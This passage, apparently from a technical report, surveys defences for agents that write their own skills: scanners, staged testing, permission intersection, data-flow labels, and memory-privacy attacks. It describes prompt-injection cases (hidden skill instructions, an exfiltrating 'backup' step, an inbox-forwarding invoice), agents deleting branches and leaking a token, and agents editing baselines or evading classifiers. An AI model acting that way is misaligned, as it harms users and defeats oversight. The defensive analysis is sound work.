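A content scanner is cheaper than a model and gives the same answer every time, but it detects only what matches its patterns. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner on 266 malicious skills they had made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 93% of those that stole data, because code that reads a password file, encodes it and sends it to a website is recognisable. It caught only 5 of the 12 skills with hidden instructions in prose, and those five also contained code.

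The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. These skills used ordinary delete commands, which a legitimate clean-up skill also needs. The samples for these attacks are small, but the same problem applies to other skills that delete files, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user wants to keep, and the skill file doesn't contain that information.

Ordinary code scanners do no better on prose. Liu and colleagues ran three of them on 100 skills, and none found any of the hidden instructions. Their own scanner, which combined patterns written for skills with a language model that judged the text, found 78.6% of them.

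Scanners also raise many false alarms. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes one that reported a code injection whenever it found `re.compile()`, a harmless Python function that prepares a text search. At most 1.1% of the skills that scanner flagged were malicious.

A scanner can look much better in a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills than it would where malicious skills are rare. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 91% of the malicious ones but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. If one skill in 100 were malicious, a scanner with those rates would flag about 5,500 of every 10,000 skills. Only 91 of those would be malicious, so few owners would keep reading its warnings.

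With a small language model added, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 of the harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues did better with a system that also runs the skill in a sandbox and gives all the evidence to a language model. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills with five false alarms. The sandbox run helped most, but one run may not trigger a skill's harmful behaviour, so a clean result doesn't prove that the skill is safe.

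Permission rules have a similar limitation. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules people had written in CLAUDE.md files. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, but human labels support a much lower figure. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect what the agent is committing.

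These limits help explain why a scanner stopped only one of the 40 attacks in Lin and colleagues' tests on Hermes. The false account number in the bookkeeping agent's payment skill would be even harder to detect, because it looks like any other account number. The company would have to compare it with a trusted record or phone the supplier.

### Testing a change before it takes effect

A test can reveal problems that nobody would notice by reading a skill. The company could put each shared skill through these steps:

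1. The harness saves the change as a candidate that ordinary sessions don't load. It records the previous version, the session that produced the change and the documents the agent had read.
2. It runs the agent with and without the candidate on a fixed set of ordinary tasks and a separate set of safety tests.
3. If the candidate passes, the harness activates it in a few sessions and monitors them for errors and complaints.
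4. The harness then extends the change to the other sessions, or restores the previous version if results get worse.

For the bookkeeping agent, the ordinary tasks could be old statements with known balances. One safety test could be an invoice with a hidden instruction, and another could be a request to post an entry to a closed accounting period. The agent shouldn't be able to see some of these tests, so that it can't write a skill just to pass them.

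Anthropic followed much of this procedure when it strengthened auto mode's classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. After Anthropic made its changes, Apollo tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Counting the new failures separately is useful because the average could improve even if the classifier lost an important check.

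Trying a change in a few sessions first, which software companies call a canary release, mainly limits the damage. If a fault affects 1% of sessions, it has only a 39% chance of appearing in a trial of 50. The company should start with sessions in which a person already checks the agent's work.

#### What can't the owner roll back?

Restoring an old skill changes what the agent does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. Deleting the skill that led the agent to pay the dishonest supplier won't recover the money. The company may be able to correct the ledger, but only if it knows which entries to check, so the harness should record which version of each skill every session loaded.

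Anthropic lists comparable incidents from its own use of agents. One agent deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Restoring the agent's old configuration would not undo either action. The engineer would have to cancel the token, and someone would have to restore the branches from another copy.

For this reason, tests and limited releases can't replace approval for irreversible actions. The company could let a new import skill post draft entries during its trial, but a new payment skill should only prepare payments for a person to send.

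### How can every version pass while safety gets worse?

Suppose the company accepts any new version whose safety score is at most 2% below that of the version before. If every version uses the whole allowance, the tenth retains this share of the original score:

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

An agent that began by passing 90% of its safety tests would now pass about 74%, even though every version met the rule. Comparing each version with the original would catch the decline much sooner. If the company allowed a total loss of 5%, the third version would fail, because it would keep only about 94% of the original pass rate ($0.98^3 \approx 0.94$).

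Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiment is a real example of slow decline, though in task performance rather than safety. A 2% rule would have caught the large drop after the first rewrite. But the next 29 rewrites lowered the score by an average of less than 1% each, so most of them could have passed a comparison with the previous version.

If the company rejected every change that lowered the test score, it would reject many harmless ones, because scores vary by chance. With 200 independent tests and a true pass rate of 90%, the score typically varies by about two percentage points. Comparing scores with a fixed baseline avoids much of this problem because the accumulated loss eventually becomes too large to be due to chance.

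The agent must also be unable to change the baseline. Otherwise, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed point of comparison. The company should keep the tests, the original scores and the program that compares them where the agent can't edit them. It will sometimes need to update the tests, for example when tax rules change. A person should then choose the new baseline, because a program that automatically adopted each accepted version as the baseline would bring back the original problem.

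### Reviewers that write their own checks

Fixed tests and scanners can miss new kinds of attack, which is an argument for letting the reviewer learn too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes its own safety checks. Each check, called a guardrail tool, is a small Python program that reads a request and the agent's planned action and reports whether it found a risk.

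When a risk seems to need a tool, EVOLVE writes one, looks for a similar tool in its library, and merges the two if it finds one. It then runs the result in a sandbox, and a part called the auditor looks for ten kinds of security flaw. The auditor can repair a faulty tool up to three times before EVOLVE discards it, and only tools that pass enter the library.

Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four other safety systems on three benchmarks, using four models. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses unsafe actions or raises false alarms. EVOLVE scored between 0.87 and 0.92 and came first in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. Its lead over the next best system ranged from 0.01 to more than 0.4.

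It's less clear how much of this success comes from accumulating tools. On one benchmark, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 when EVOLVE couldn't reuse old tools, but to 0.64 when it had to choose from a fixed list of risks. In another test, a frozen tool library raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2%, mostly by reducing false alarms, but EVOLVE had built that library while working through the same 252 cases. A reviewer that wrote a new check for each case and then discarded it might therefore do almost as well, with no growing library to protect.

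Although EVOLVE's instructions asked for secure code, an average of more than 20% of the new tools had security flaws with two of the models. Repair reduced this proportion considerably, for example from 44.8% to 8.2% among programming tools written with DeepSeek.

#### Who audits the auditor?

EVOLVE's auditor has its own instructions but runs on the same underlying model as the part that writes the tools, so both may miss the same flaws. To check the auditor, Yang and colleagues asked four security researchers who hadn't worked on EVOLVE to inspect samples of its tools without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The researchers found flaws in 86 of 360 tools before repair and 26 of 360 afterwards. The auditor had missed six of those 26.

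This is good evidence that the auditor can find common coding flaws. The auditor is weaker at deciding whether an agent's action is safe, agreeing with human experts in only 80% to 83% of 450 cases. Its instructions for that decision also tell it to be cautious about rejecting a request, because the request has already passed the guardrail tools. The auditor may therefore be less likely to reject a request that a tool wrongly passed.

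The audit doesn't test each new version of a tool against a fixed set of attacks either. When EVOLVE merges two tools, the new tool's code could be secure but miss something that one of the originals detected. Over many merges, the library could gradually lose protection, as any other part of an agent could.

The bookkeeping company could still use a system like EVOLVE to propose new checks. But it should run every revised check against the attacks that earlier versions caught, using tests EVOLVE can't edit. A person should also regularly inspect a sample of the tools the auditor accepts.

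## How can new skills, tools and subagents be kept from gaining new powers?

People, classifiers and scanners can stop a bad change only if they detect it, and they often don't. Another approach is to let the agent write any skills and tools, but keep its permissions where it can't edit them. A bad skill can still contain bad advice, but it can't give the agent new powers.

### Three lists of permissions

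Under this design, a call goes ahead only if the agent holds the permission, the current task allows it, and the skill in use declares it. The permissions left for the call are the ones that appear on all three lists:

$$P_{\text{call}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}} \cap P_{\text{skill}}$$

Suppose the bakery's owner asks the bookkeeping agent to import a bank statement and match it against invoices. The agent loads a skill that declares two permissions, reading statements and sending web requests.

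| Permission | Agent holds it | Task allows it | Skill declares it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Write to the ledger | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Email the owner | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Send web requests | No | No | Yes | Blocked |

The only permission left is reading statements. The skill gains nothing by declaring web requests, because the agent never had that permission. The skill also can't write to the ledger, so if it is supposed to import the rows as well as correct them, its author would have to add ledger writes to the declaration.

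The agent can write the skill's list itself without gaining any power, because the skill never gets more than the agent holds and the task allows. The agent must not be able to change the lists that set those two limits. If it declared every permission it could think of, perhaps because it followed instructions in a dishonest invoice, the skill's list would add no protection. That list is more useful when someone else has checked it.

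Each task needs its own list of permitted actions because the actions a skill needs vary by task. *SkillScope* (2026) judges whether an action is excessive by what the user asked for. For example, a skill may need to email the owner when the task is to send a monthly summary, but not when it is to import a statement.

A harness can't easily trace a call to the skill that led to it, because a text skill joins everything else in the context window and keeps influencing the agent after it has moved to other work. One solution is to run each skill in a separate subagent that has only the permissions the rule leaves it. For the bakery, the subagent would read the statement and return the corrected rows, and the main agent would post them.

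### SkillGuard: a list for each skill

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, tested what happens when skills have to declare their permissions. Their system works like the permission prompts on an Android phone:

1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. An entry can allow an action, deny it or require the user's confirmation, and can add a condition such as "only inside the workspace".
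2. When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to the session's policy, which starts with a few defaults.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a standard permission, such as posting to the web, and looks for a matching entry.
4. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse. An approval for the session keeps the entry's original conditions.
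5. For a shell command, a small read-only agent also works out which permissions the command and its scripts would use. SkillGuard checks these too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that sent the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest didn't include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script without needing to evaluate whether a backup was reasonable.

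Pan and colleagues used 50 skills, each with a harmful instruction that either blended in with the rest of the text or stood out. The table shows results first without SkillGuard, then with it. The last column comes from the runs with blended-in instructions.

| Agent and model | Blended-in attacks that worked | Obvious attacks that worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
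| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the attacks, which is useful but far from complete protection. Codex benefited the most but also accounted for all the lost tasks, probably because some manifests left out permissions it needed for the way it works.

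Token use rose by 24.7% on average. The effect on running time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Codex tended to make a new plan, and its average run grew from 190 to 365 seconds. Claude Code tended to stop, so its average run fell from 338 to 193 seconds.

The test approved every declared permission automatically, so Pan and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the protection. Real users could refuse suspicious requests, but they might not add much protection because they accept nearly all prompts. The test also favored the defense, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean version of each skill, before the attack. An attacker who publishes a skill would also write its manifest, and could declare web access in it.

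SkillGuard also differs from the rule above because loading a manifest adds permissions to the session, so a skill the agent wrote for itself could widen the policy. SkillGuard checks calls against the policy for the whole session, so one skill could apparently use a permission that another declared. A company that lets its agents write skills should treat the manifest as a request and compare it with a fixed list.

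### When two permitted steps leak data

Some attacks got past SkillGuard by using permissions that the skill needed. In one, the harmful instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Because the skill was for sending email, its manifest already allowed the necessary web requests. Reading the inbox and sending a message were each legitimate, and only the combination was harmful.

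The bookkeeping agent would have the same problem if the company let it look up exchange rates online. A skill could read the bakery's statement and then put the landlord's name in the web address it requests. All three lists would allow both steps, and the name would end up in the records of the exchange-rate site.

A separate rule for data flow has to follow the information from one step to the next. In its simplest form, the harness gives each source a sensitivity level. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the highest level among them, and the harness sends it only to a recipient cleared for that level:

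$$\ell(x) = \max_i \ell(x_i), \qquad \text{send } x \text{ to } s \text{ only if } \ell(x) \le c(s)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the sensitivity of the data $x$, the $x_i$ are its sources, and $c(s)$ is the highest level that recipient $s$ may receive. The exchange-rate site would have the lowest clearance, so it couldn't receive a request that drew on the statement.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window a model used, so a cautious harness has to treat all of it as used. Once the agent had read the statement, even a harmless request for today's exchange rate would carry the statement's label. To avoid this, the agent would have to look up the rate before reading the statement, or give the job to a subagent that had not read it.

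### Agent libOS: permissions and data flow together

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) combines both rules in a software layer between the agent and the computer. The layer treats each agent as an operating system treats a running program, with its own identity, permissions and resources. The agent can write skills, generate tools and start other agents, but doing so doesn't give it rights over existing files or services.

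Before an action, Agent libOS requires all of the following:

- the agent is still running and holds a permission for that exact resource
- the action falls within any limit set for the task
- a fixed policy or a person approves it
- enough of the agent's budget remains
- the action goes through one of the system's own controlled operations

No condition can replace another. If a person approves an action the agent has no permission to take, the action still fails. This is stricter than an ordinary approval prompt, where a careless "yes" is enough to allow the action.

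A tool that the agent writes runs as a separate program that can make requests to Agent libOS in only one way, so its requests go through the same checks. As an exception, an agent that creates an object in its memory normally receives the right to use that object, since this gives the agent no access to anything that already existed.

#### How Agent libOS limits data flow

Agent libOS labels data leaving the system with its sensitivity, the customer it belongs to and how far to trust it. It also keeps a list of recipients, which the model can't edit. Recipients not on the list can receive only data of normal sensitivity. For some other recipients, a person can authorise a single release, which covers one exact message to one recipient and expires once used. The data keeps its label, so the next message needs a new release.

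The trust label guards against bad data coming in. An operation can require its data to have a minimum level of trust, and permission to reveal a secret doesn't waive that requirement. A payment tool could then reject an account number taken from an invoice. As with sensitivity, mixed data takes the most cautious label, which here is the lowest level of trust. The company would therefore probably have to keep the supplier records separate from the invoices for genuine payments to go through.

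#### How it handles a crash or an old copy

Agent libOS records an action before carrying it out and checks the permissions again immediately before the action starts. If the system crashes after sending a payment to a supplier but before receiving confirmation, it marks the result as unknown and doesn't automatically retry, whereas a simpler harness might retry and pay the supplier twice.

When someone starts a new agent from a saved copy of an old one, Agent libOS removes any permissions revoked since the copy was made. The bookkeeping company could then restore last month's agent to get rid of a harmful skill without also restoring bank access it has since revoked.

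#### What the tests show

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through Agent libOS, three simpler set-ups, and versions with one protection removed. A version without the approval check had no unauthorised actions and is not in the table.

| Set-up | Tasks that passed the safety test | Unauthorised actions | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
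| Direct tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Rules for broad categories of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS, memory areas not separated | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS, copied agents keep broad permissions | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The perfect score means that the software enforced its rules in the cases Zhang wrote. It doesn't estimate how often real attacks would fail, because a script chose the actions and the simpler set-ups were deliberately basic. The last two rows are more informative because they show that separating memory and narrowing permissions each stopped something the other checks missed.

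Zhang also ran 12 longer jobs with a real model, including a refund on a test website where a customer's message contained a hidden instruction. All 12 were safe and successful, but with so few runs the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The evaluation doesn't measure how much the permission checks slow an agent down. In a separate comparison, showing the model only the tools its current skills need, instead of every tool at once, cut prompt tokens by about a third but raised the number of model calls per task from 3.7 to 6.6.

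Agent libOS also depends on the software around it. Outside tool servers and approved shell programs can run with the full rights of the user's account, so Zhang recommends putting them in a container or virtual machine if they need stronger isolation. The system can't control what a trusted recipient does with the data it receives, and it doesn't prevent prompt injection from leading the agent to do something harmful that the task allows.

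### Permissions that can only narrow

A fixed list of permissions for each task is easy to protect, but an agent doesn't always know at the start what a task will require. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the list during the task. The model can remove permissions immediately but needs approval to add any.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice:

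1. A model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. Alice's email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posts to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
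4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the policy would widen again, and the approver can refuse.

The model doesn't decide whether a revision is wider. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

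A program called an SMT solver checks whether a new policy adds powers by searching for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. It uses only the rules, so text in an email can't change the result.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often. However, they approved every widening of the policy automatically to imitate a careless user, so the test measured how well the model wrote policies, not how much the narrowing rule helped. With the first policy and no revisions, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

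Only 6% of revisions widened the policy, so a person reviewing just those would have few decisions to make. That is probably a better use of people's attention than a prompt for every action. The main results come from GPT-4o, an old model that is much easier to fool than current ones. The system would prevent fewer attacks on a current model because fewer would succeed without it.

Progent can also place a fixed policy above the one the model writes. *Trident* (2026) similarly has a root policy that neither the agent nor the user can change. The root policy can contain trusted lists, such as the suppliers a company has on file. Trident can also require steps to happen in order. In one example, the agent may read an email and reply to its sender, but it can't make a payment until it knows which supplier to pay. If the bookkeeping company's list included account numbers, the dishonest supplier's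 new account would fail the check however convincing the invoice was.

Permissions should also expire. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's reason for granting it no longer applies, or use it for a different purpose. Researchers have given this little attention. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with an agent's authority at all. For the bookkeeping agent, the simplest remedy is to end the task's permissions when the task ends.

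### What may a subagent do?

A subagent should receive no permission that its parent lacks. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a short proof for skills that call other skills, and the same reasoning applies to agents. If each one passes on only permissions it holds, then

$$P_k \subseteq P_{k-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq P_1$$

and the last in the chain can't have more power than the first. The harness therefore only has to check each handover, however long the chain becomes.

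This sets a maximum, but the parent still has to decide how much to pass on. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers of subagents. For every model, subagents used less than half of the files they had permission to open, with Claude Fable 5 doing best at 49.2%. The extra access didn't help the subagents complete more tasks. Some of the unused access may have been a sensible precaution, so these figures somewhat overstate the waste, but they suggest that companies shouldn't rely on the parent's judgment alone.

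#### Inherited permissions in Docker and Claude Code

Docker, the container software company, has an agent harness whose safety modes range from asking about every tool call to allowing every one. According to its *Permissions* page, a subagent inherits the mode of the session that started it. The subagent's author can set a different default, but the inherited mode still applies. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode.

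Claude Code does something similar in auto mode, where it ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's own file, so an agent can't escape its limits by writing a subagent with a looser mode. But both products apparently ignore stricter modes too. If a user lets the main agent run everything without asking, a subagent that its author meant to be cautious will also run everything without asking. It would be better to apply whichever mode is stricter, the main agent's or the subagent's.

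Docker also warns that its permissions run on the user's side and aren't a security boundary for agents the user doesn't trust. It recommends running those agents in a sandbox.

#### Checks before, during and after the work

Besides limiting what a subagent may do, a harness can review its task, its actions and its final report, as Claude Code's classifier does. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules that allow all subagents, so these rules can't let a subagent start without a review of its task. The subagent's actions then go through the same checks as its parent's.

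Each check covers something the others can miss. A request to "tidy up the bakery's records" sounds harmless, and only the subagent's actions would show that it had started deleting invoices. The report needs a check because an instruction hidden in an invoice could reach the parent through the subagent's summary. But Claude Code only adds a warning to a suspicious report, or a note to verify the work if the classifier is unavailable. For an agent that can make payments, holding the report back would be safer.

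A subagent with few permissions can also cause harm by persuading a more powerful agent to act for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, and *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it among agents. Lin and colleagues warn more broadly that one compromised agent can spread harmful instructions to others through the knowledge they share. Claude Code's classifier therefore also reviews messages between agents before delivery. An agent could avoid all these checks by launching a separate agent program from the command line, so by default the classifier blocks agents that would run without approval or a sandbox.

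#### Limits on number, depth and spending

Subagents that can start their own subagents multiply quickly. If each agent starts five others, and this continues for four levels below the first agent, the total is

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

With 781 agents, a limit of 100 model calls per agent would still allow 78,100 calls. Agent libOS avoids this by counting each subagent's use against the budgets of its parent and every agent above it. If the first agent has a budget of 100 calls, it shares those 100 calls with all the agents below it. The budgets also cover tokens, data transfers and processor time. They don't cover money, so a company would need a separate spending limit.

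Even with a shared budget, there should be limits on how many subagents can be created and how many levels deep they can go. Hundreds of agents could overload a service at once even if each used very little. Every handover also replaces the original request with a summary, so an agent four levels down may not know who wanted the work or what the owner had ruled out. The bookkeeping agent rarely needs more than one level of subagents. The company could allow one subagent per statement, up to perhaps five at a time, and stop subagents from starting others.

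### Are permission lists too coarse, or too tedious to write?

A permission such as "send web requests" is too coarse if it covers both a trusted email service and an attacker's server. Pan and colleagues conclude the same from SkillGuard's failures and suggest listing the permitted web addresses. Progent's rules already go further and can limit a tool to one recipient or a certain number of messages.

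More detailed permissions can't prevent every harmful action. In another attack that got past SkillGuard, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it was supposed to edit. No list of permitted files or addresses could have separated the harmful edit from a useful one. The bookkeeping agent could likewise record an expense in the wrong category using only its permission to write to the ledger. The company still needs tests and an accountant's review to catch such mistakes.

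Detailed rules are also tedious to write by hand. SkillGuard's manifests needed an average of 7.4 permissions per skill, which is manageable for ten skills but not for thousands. Progent shows that a model can write rules for each task before reading any text from outsiders.

Training can also make models better at this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a model on examples built from the steps in existing skills, because those steps indicate which tools and files a job requires. On Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, the share of permitted files that subagents actually used rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, higher than for any of the twelve models in the original test. The tighter permissions did not reduce task success, which rose from 45.0% to 56.6%.

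A model that writes the task's list can still make mistakes, so a person should write the outer limit. At the bookkeeping company, that person would write one list for all its agents, which is much less work than writing one for each skill or customer.

The objection is strongest for agents with a command line. A single permission to run commands covers almost everything the user's account can do, and SkillGuard had to add a second agent to work out what each command would involve. Agent libOS instead limits what the agent can do with Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Some Git options can start other programs or send files elsewhere, so the agent gets a set of narrow operations rather than the full command. But this restriction fails if the agent can also run a general-purpose program that calls Git.

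A programming agent would be much less useful without a command line, so it needs a sandbox as well as permission lists. The bookkeeping agent doesn't need a command line, because its work consists of a few operations, such as reading a statement and posting an entry, and the company can give it a separate tool for each.

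## How can shared learning expose one customer's data to another?

An agent with tight permissions can still pass on private information through what it writes. For example, details from the bakery's statement can reach other firms through a shared skill without any agent exceeding its permissions.

### Why do providers want shared learning?

Suppose 200 of the company's customers use the bank with the swapped columns. If their agents learn separately, each agent has to work out the same fix. With shared learning, one agent works it out and the rest start with the answer.

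*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit with five invented users and seven combinations of model and harness. The agents worked on programming, command-line and spreadsheet tasks for three rounds, and a separate model wrote lessons from their sessions. Memory that only the same user and agent could read raised the pass rate by 4.3 percentage points, while a single memory shared by everybody raised it by 11.5 points. The researchers' own system, MIXUA, controls who may read each lesson, and its best version raised the pass rate by 16.3 points.

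One lesson concerned how the programming language Dart reports file errors. An agent learned it while working for one user, and it later reached another user's agent, which ran on a different model. The second agent had failed the same task in all three runs without memory, but passed all three with the lesson.

Sharing also helped with tasks that nobody had tried before. In a test with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA gained 10.1 points on these tasks, compared with 2.5 for private memory. But the benefit may shrink as more customers join. In a single run with 100 users, MIXUA gained only 5.8 points overall, and the cost per task rose from $0.41 to $3.39, mostly because of writing the lessons.

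### Four ways out of the bakery's account

| Route | What the company shares | What another customer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted detail | A skill that shows the swapped columns with a real row from the statement | The flour supplier's name and price |
| Over-specific rule | A rule for "bakeries that use Example Bank and end their year in March" | Which firm the rule came from |
| Shared memory | Notes from all customers in one searchable store | The bakery's rent, in answer to a question about local rents |
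| Model weights | A model trained on customers' records | Names and amounts that the model repeats |

An agent can pick up private details that its task doesn't require. Wang and colleagues left invented personal files, such as a half-finished loan application, in the folders where the agents worked. Agents using MIXUA opened at least one of these files in 11% to 26% of attempts, depending on the version. While solving a programming puzzle, one agent opened a passport form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into its session record. MIXUA filtered out these details before saving any lessons, but a system that saved examples straight from the session might have kept them.

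A rule can identify its source without naming it. Suppose the company has 5,000 customers, of which 4% use Example Bank, 5% are bakeries and 10% end their financial year in March. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of customers with all three is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 1$$

Anyone who knows a bakery that matches the rule's description can guess that the rule came from there, and can then learn about that bakery from the rest of the rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example from science. An agent learns one researcher's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a playbook for the whole group. The choice of methods may reveal unpublished work, which the agent may disclose when a colleague asks what the group is doing.

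Shared memory is risky because the harness typically searches it for the notes most similar to the current question and puts them in the context window. If a café asks what nearby firms pay for flour, the best match may be the bakery's notes, and the café's agent will receive them unless the harness also checks who owns each note.

*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, measures how often information becomes visible where it shouldn't. Compared with having no memory, having both private and shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5%, but it also raised the rate of these violations from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory alone, the violation rate was 10.1%. Telling the agents to protect privacy didn't eliminate the leaks from shared memory.

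A model trained on private records can repeat them, as Irregular's experiment showed. Even leaving private text out of a model's training input may not fully protect that text. *Leaky Students* (2026) examines a method in which a student model learns from its own attempts and never receives the reference answers as input. An attacker could still use the student's writing to detect which records were used in training.

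### Copying, inference and membership

The bakery could lose its privacy in three different ways:

- **Copying:** another customer obtains text or figures from the bakery's records, such as the supplier's name.
- **Inference of a fact:** another customer works out something that no saved note states, such as that the bakery is short of cash.
- **Inference of membership:** another customer learns that the bakery, or one of its records, contributed to the shared pool. If the pool holds lessons from firms that are renegotiating their debts, this alone would be damaging.

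Deleting names gives only partial protection against copying, and none against other kinds of exposure. Suppose the agent saves the note "When Moor Mill raised its flour price in March, the bakery paid its rent two weeks late." After an automatic filter removes the mill's name, the note still contains the price rise, the month and the late rent. Another baker who buys from the same mill would recognise the price rise and might know which competitor was struggling.

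*When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) tested which private traits remain in skills that models write from a person's data. Across several methods, skills written by GPT 5.4 covered 55% to 66% of the person's private traits overall, and 88% to 92% of the traits related to communication style. Explicit details such as age were not the main leak, so a filter for names and addresses would miss most of what the test found. These skills were meant to imitate a person, so a skill for importing bank statements should reveal far less.

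Separate notes can also reveal a fact together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) uses 288 invented cases, each containing a sensitive fact that an agent can work out only by combining records from several sessions. The agent might reveal that fact during an ordinary task that doesn't require it. For the bakery, one note might record a late rent payment, another a cancelled flour order and a third a question about redundancy pay. A reviewer who checked each note separately could reasonably approve all three, even though together they suggest that the bakery is in financial trouble.

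Hiding the saved text doesn't stop others from inferring what it says, because the text affects the agent's behaviour. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs a hidden skill by giving an agent harmless tasks and comparing its visible steps with and without the skill. Agents given the reconstructed skills had a success rate 6.88 percentage points higher than agents with no skills. The attack recovered working methods rather than personal details, but a method can also be confidential, for example if the bakery's accountant developed it.

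### What have attackers recovered from agents' memories?

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an agent for health records and another for online shopping. Each had a memory of 200 earlier requests, with no separation between users. The attacker could only send prompts, which asked the agent for the earlier requests it had retrieved from memory. Thirty prompts recovered 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

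The agents gave the attacker nearly all the requests they retrieved from memory. The health agent retrieved 55 different requests in response to the prompts and disclosed 50 of them, while the shopping agent disclosed 26 of 27. The attack was limited mainly by the memory search, which returned only three or four requests per prompt, often the same ones. When the health agent's memory grew to 500 requests, the attacker recovered 59, which was more in total but a smaller share of what was stored.

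Keeping each user's memory separate would greatly limit this attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a different attack that works despite that separation. The attacker controls a tool that the victim's agent uses, and text from the tool makes the agent retrieve and reveal its own user's records. For the bookkeeping company, this attacker would more likely be the maker of a malicious add-on than another customer, although a customer could also publish one.

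*MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) studies whether an attacker who already has an exact statement can tell if it is in an agent's memory. The attack asks the agent about different details of the statement and how it knows them, then scores how well the answers match. The memory in this test belonged to one user, but if customers shared a memory, any of them could ask such questions.

| Experiment | Access the attacker needs | Attempts | Result |
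|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, health agent | Prompts to an agent with a pooled memory | 30 prompts | 50 of 200 requests recovered (25%) |
| Same, shopping agent | Same | 30 prompts | 26 of 200 requests recovered (13%) |
| *Isolated but Exposed* | Control of a tool that the victim's agent uses | 20 triggers | 47% of records recovered |
| Same | Same | Unlimited triggers | 80% of records recovered |
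| Chen, Pang and Wang | Prompts to the agent, and the exact statement to test | Several questions per statement | 45% to 91% of stored statements detected, with 1% false alarms |

The membership result is less alarming for an attacker's random guesses than for a suspicion that is already strong. If a fraction $\pi$ of the statements the attacker tests are really in memory, the attack detects a share $t$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of its positive answers that are correct is

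$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

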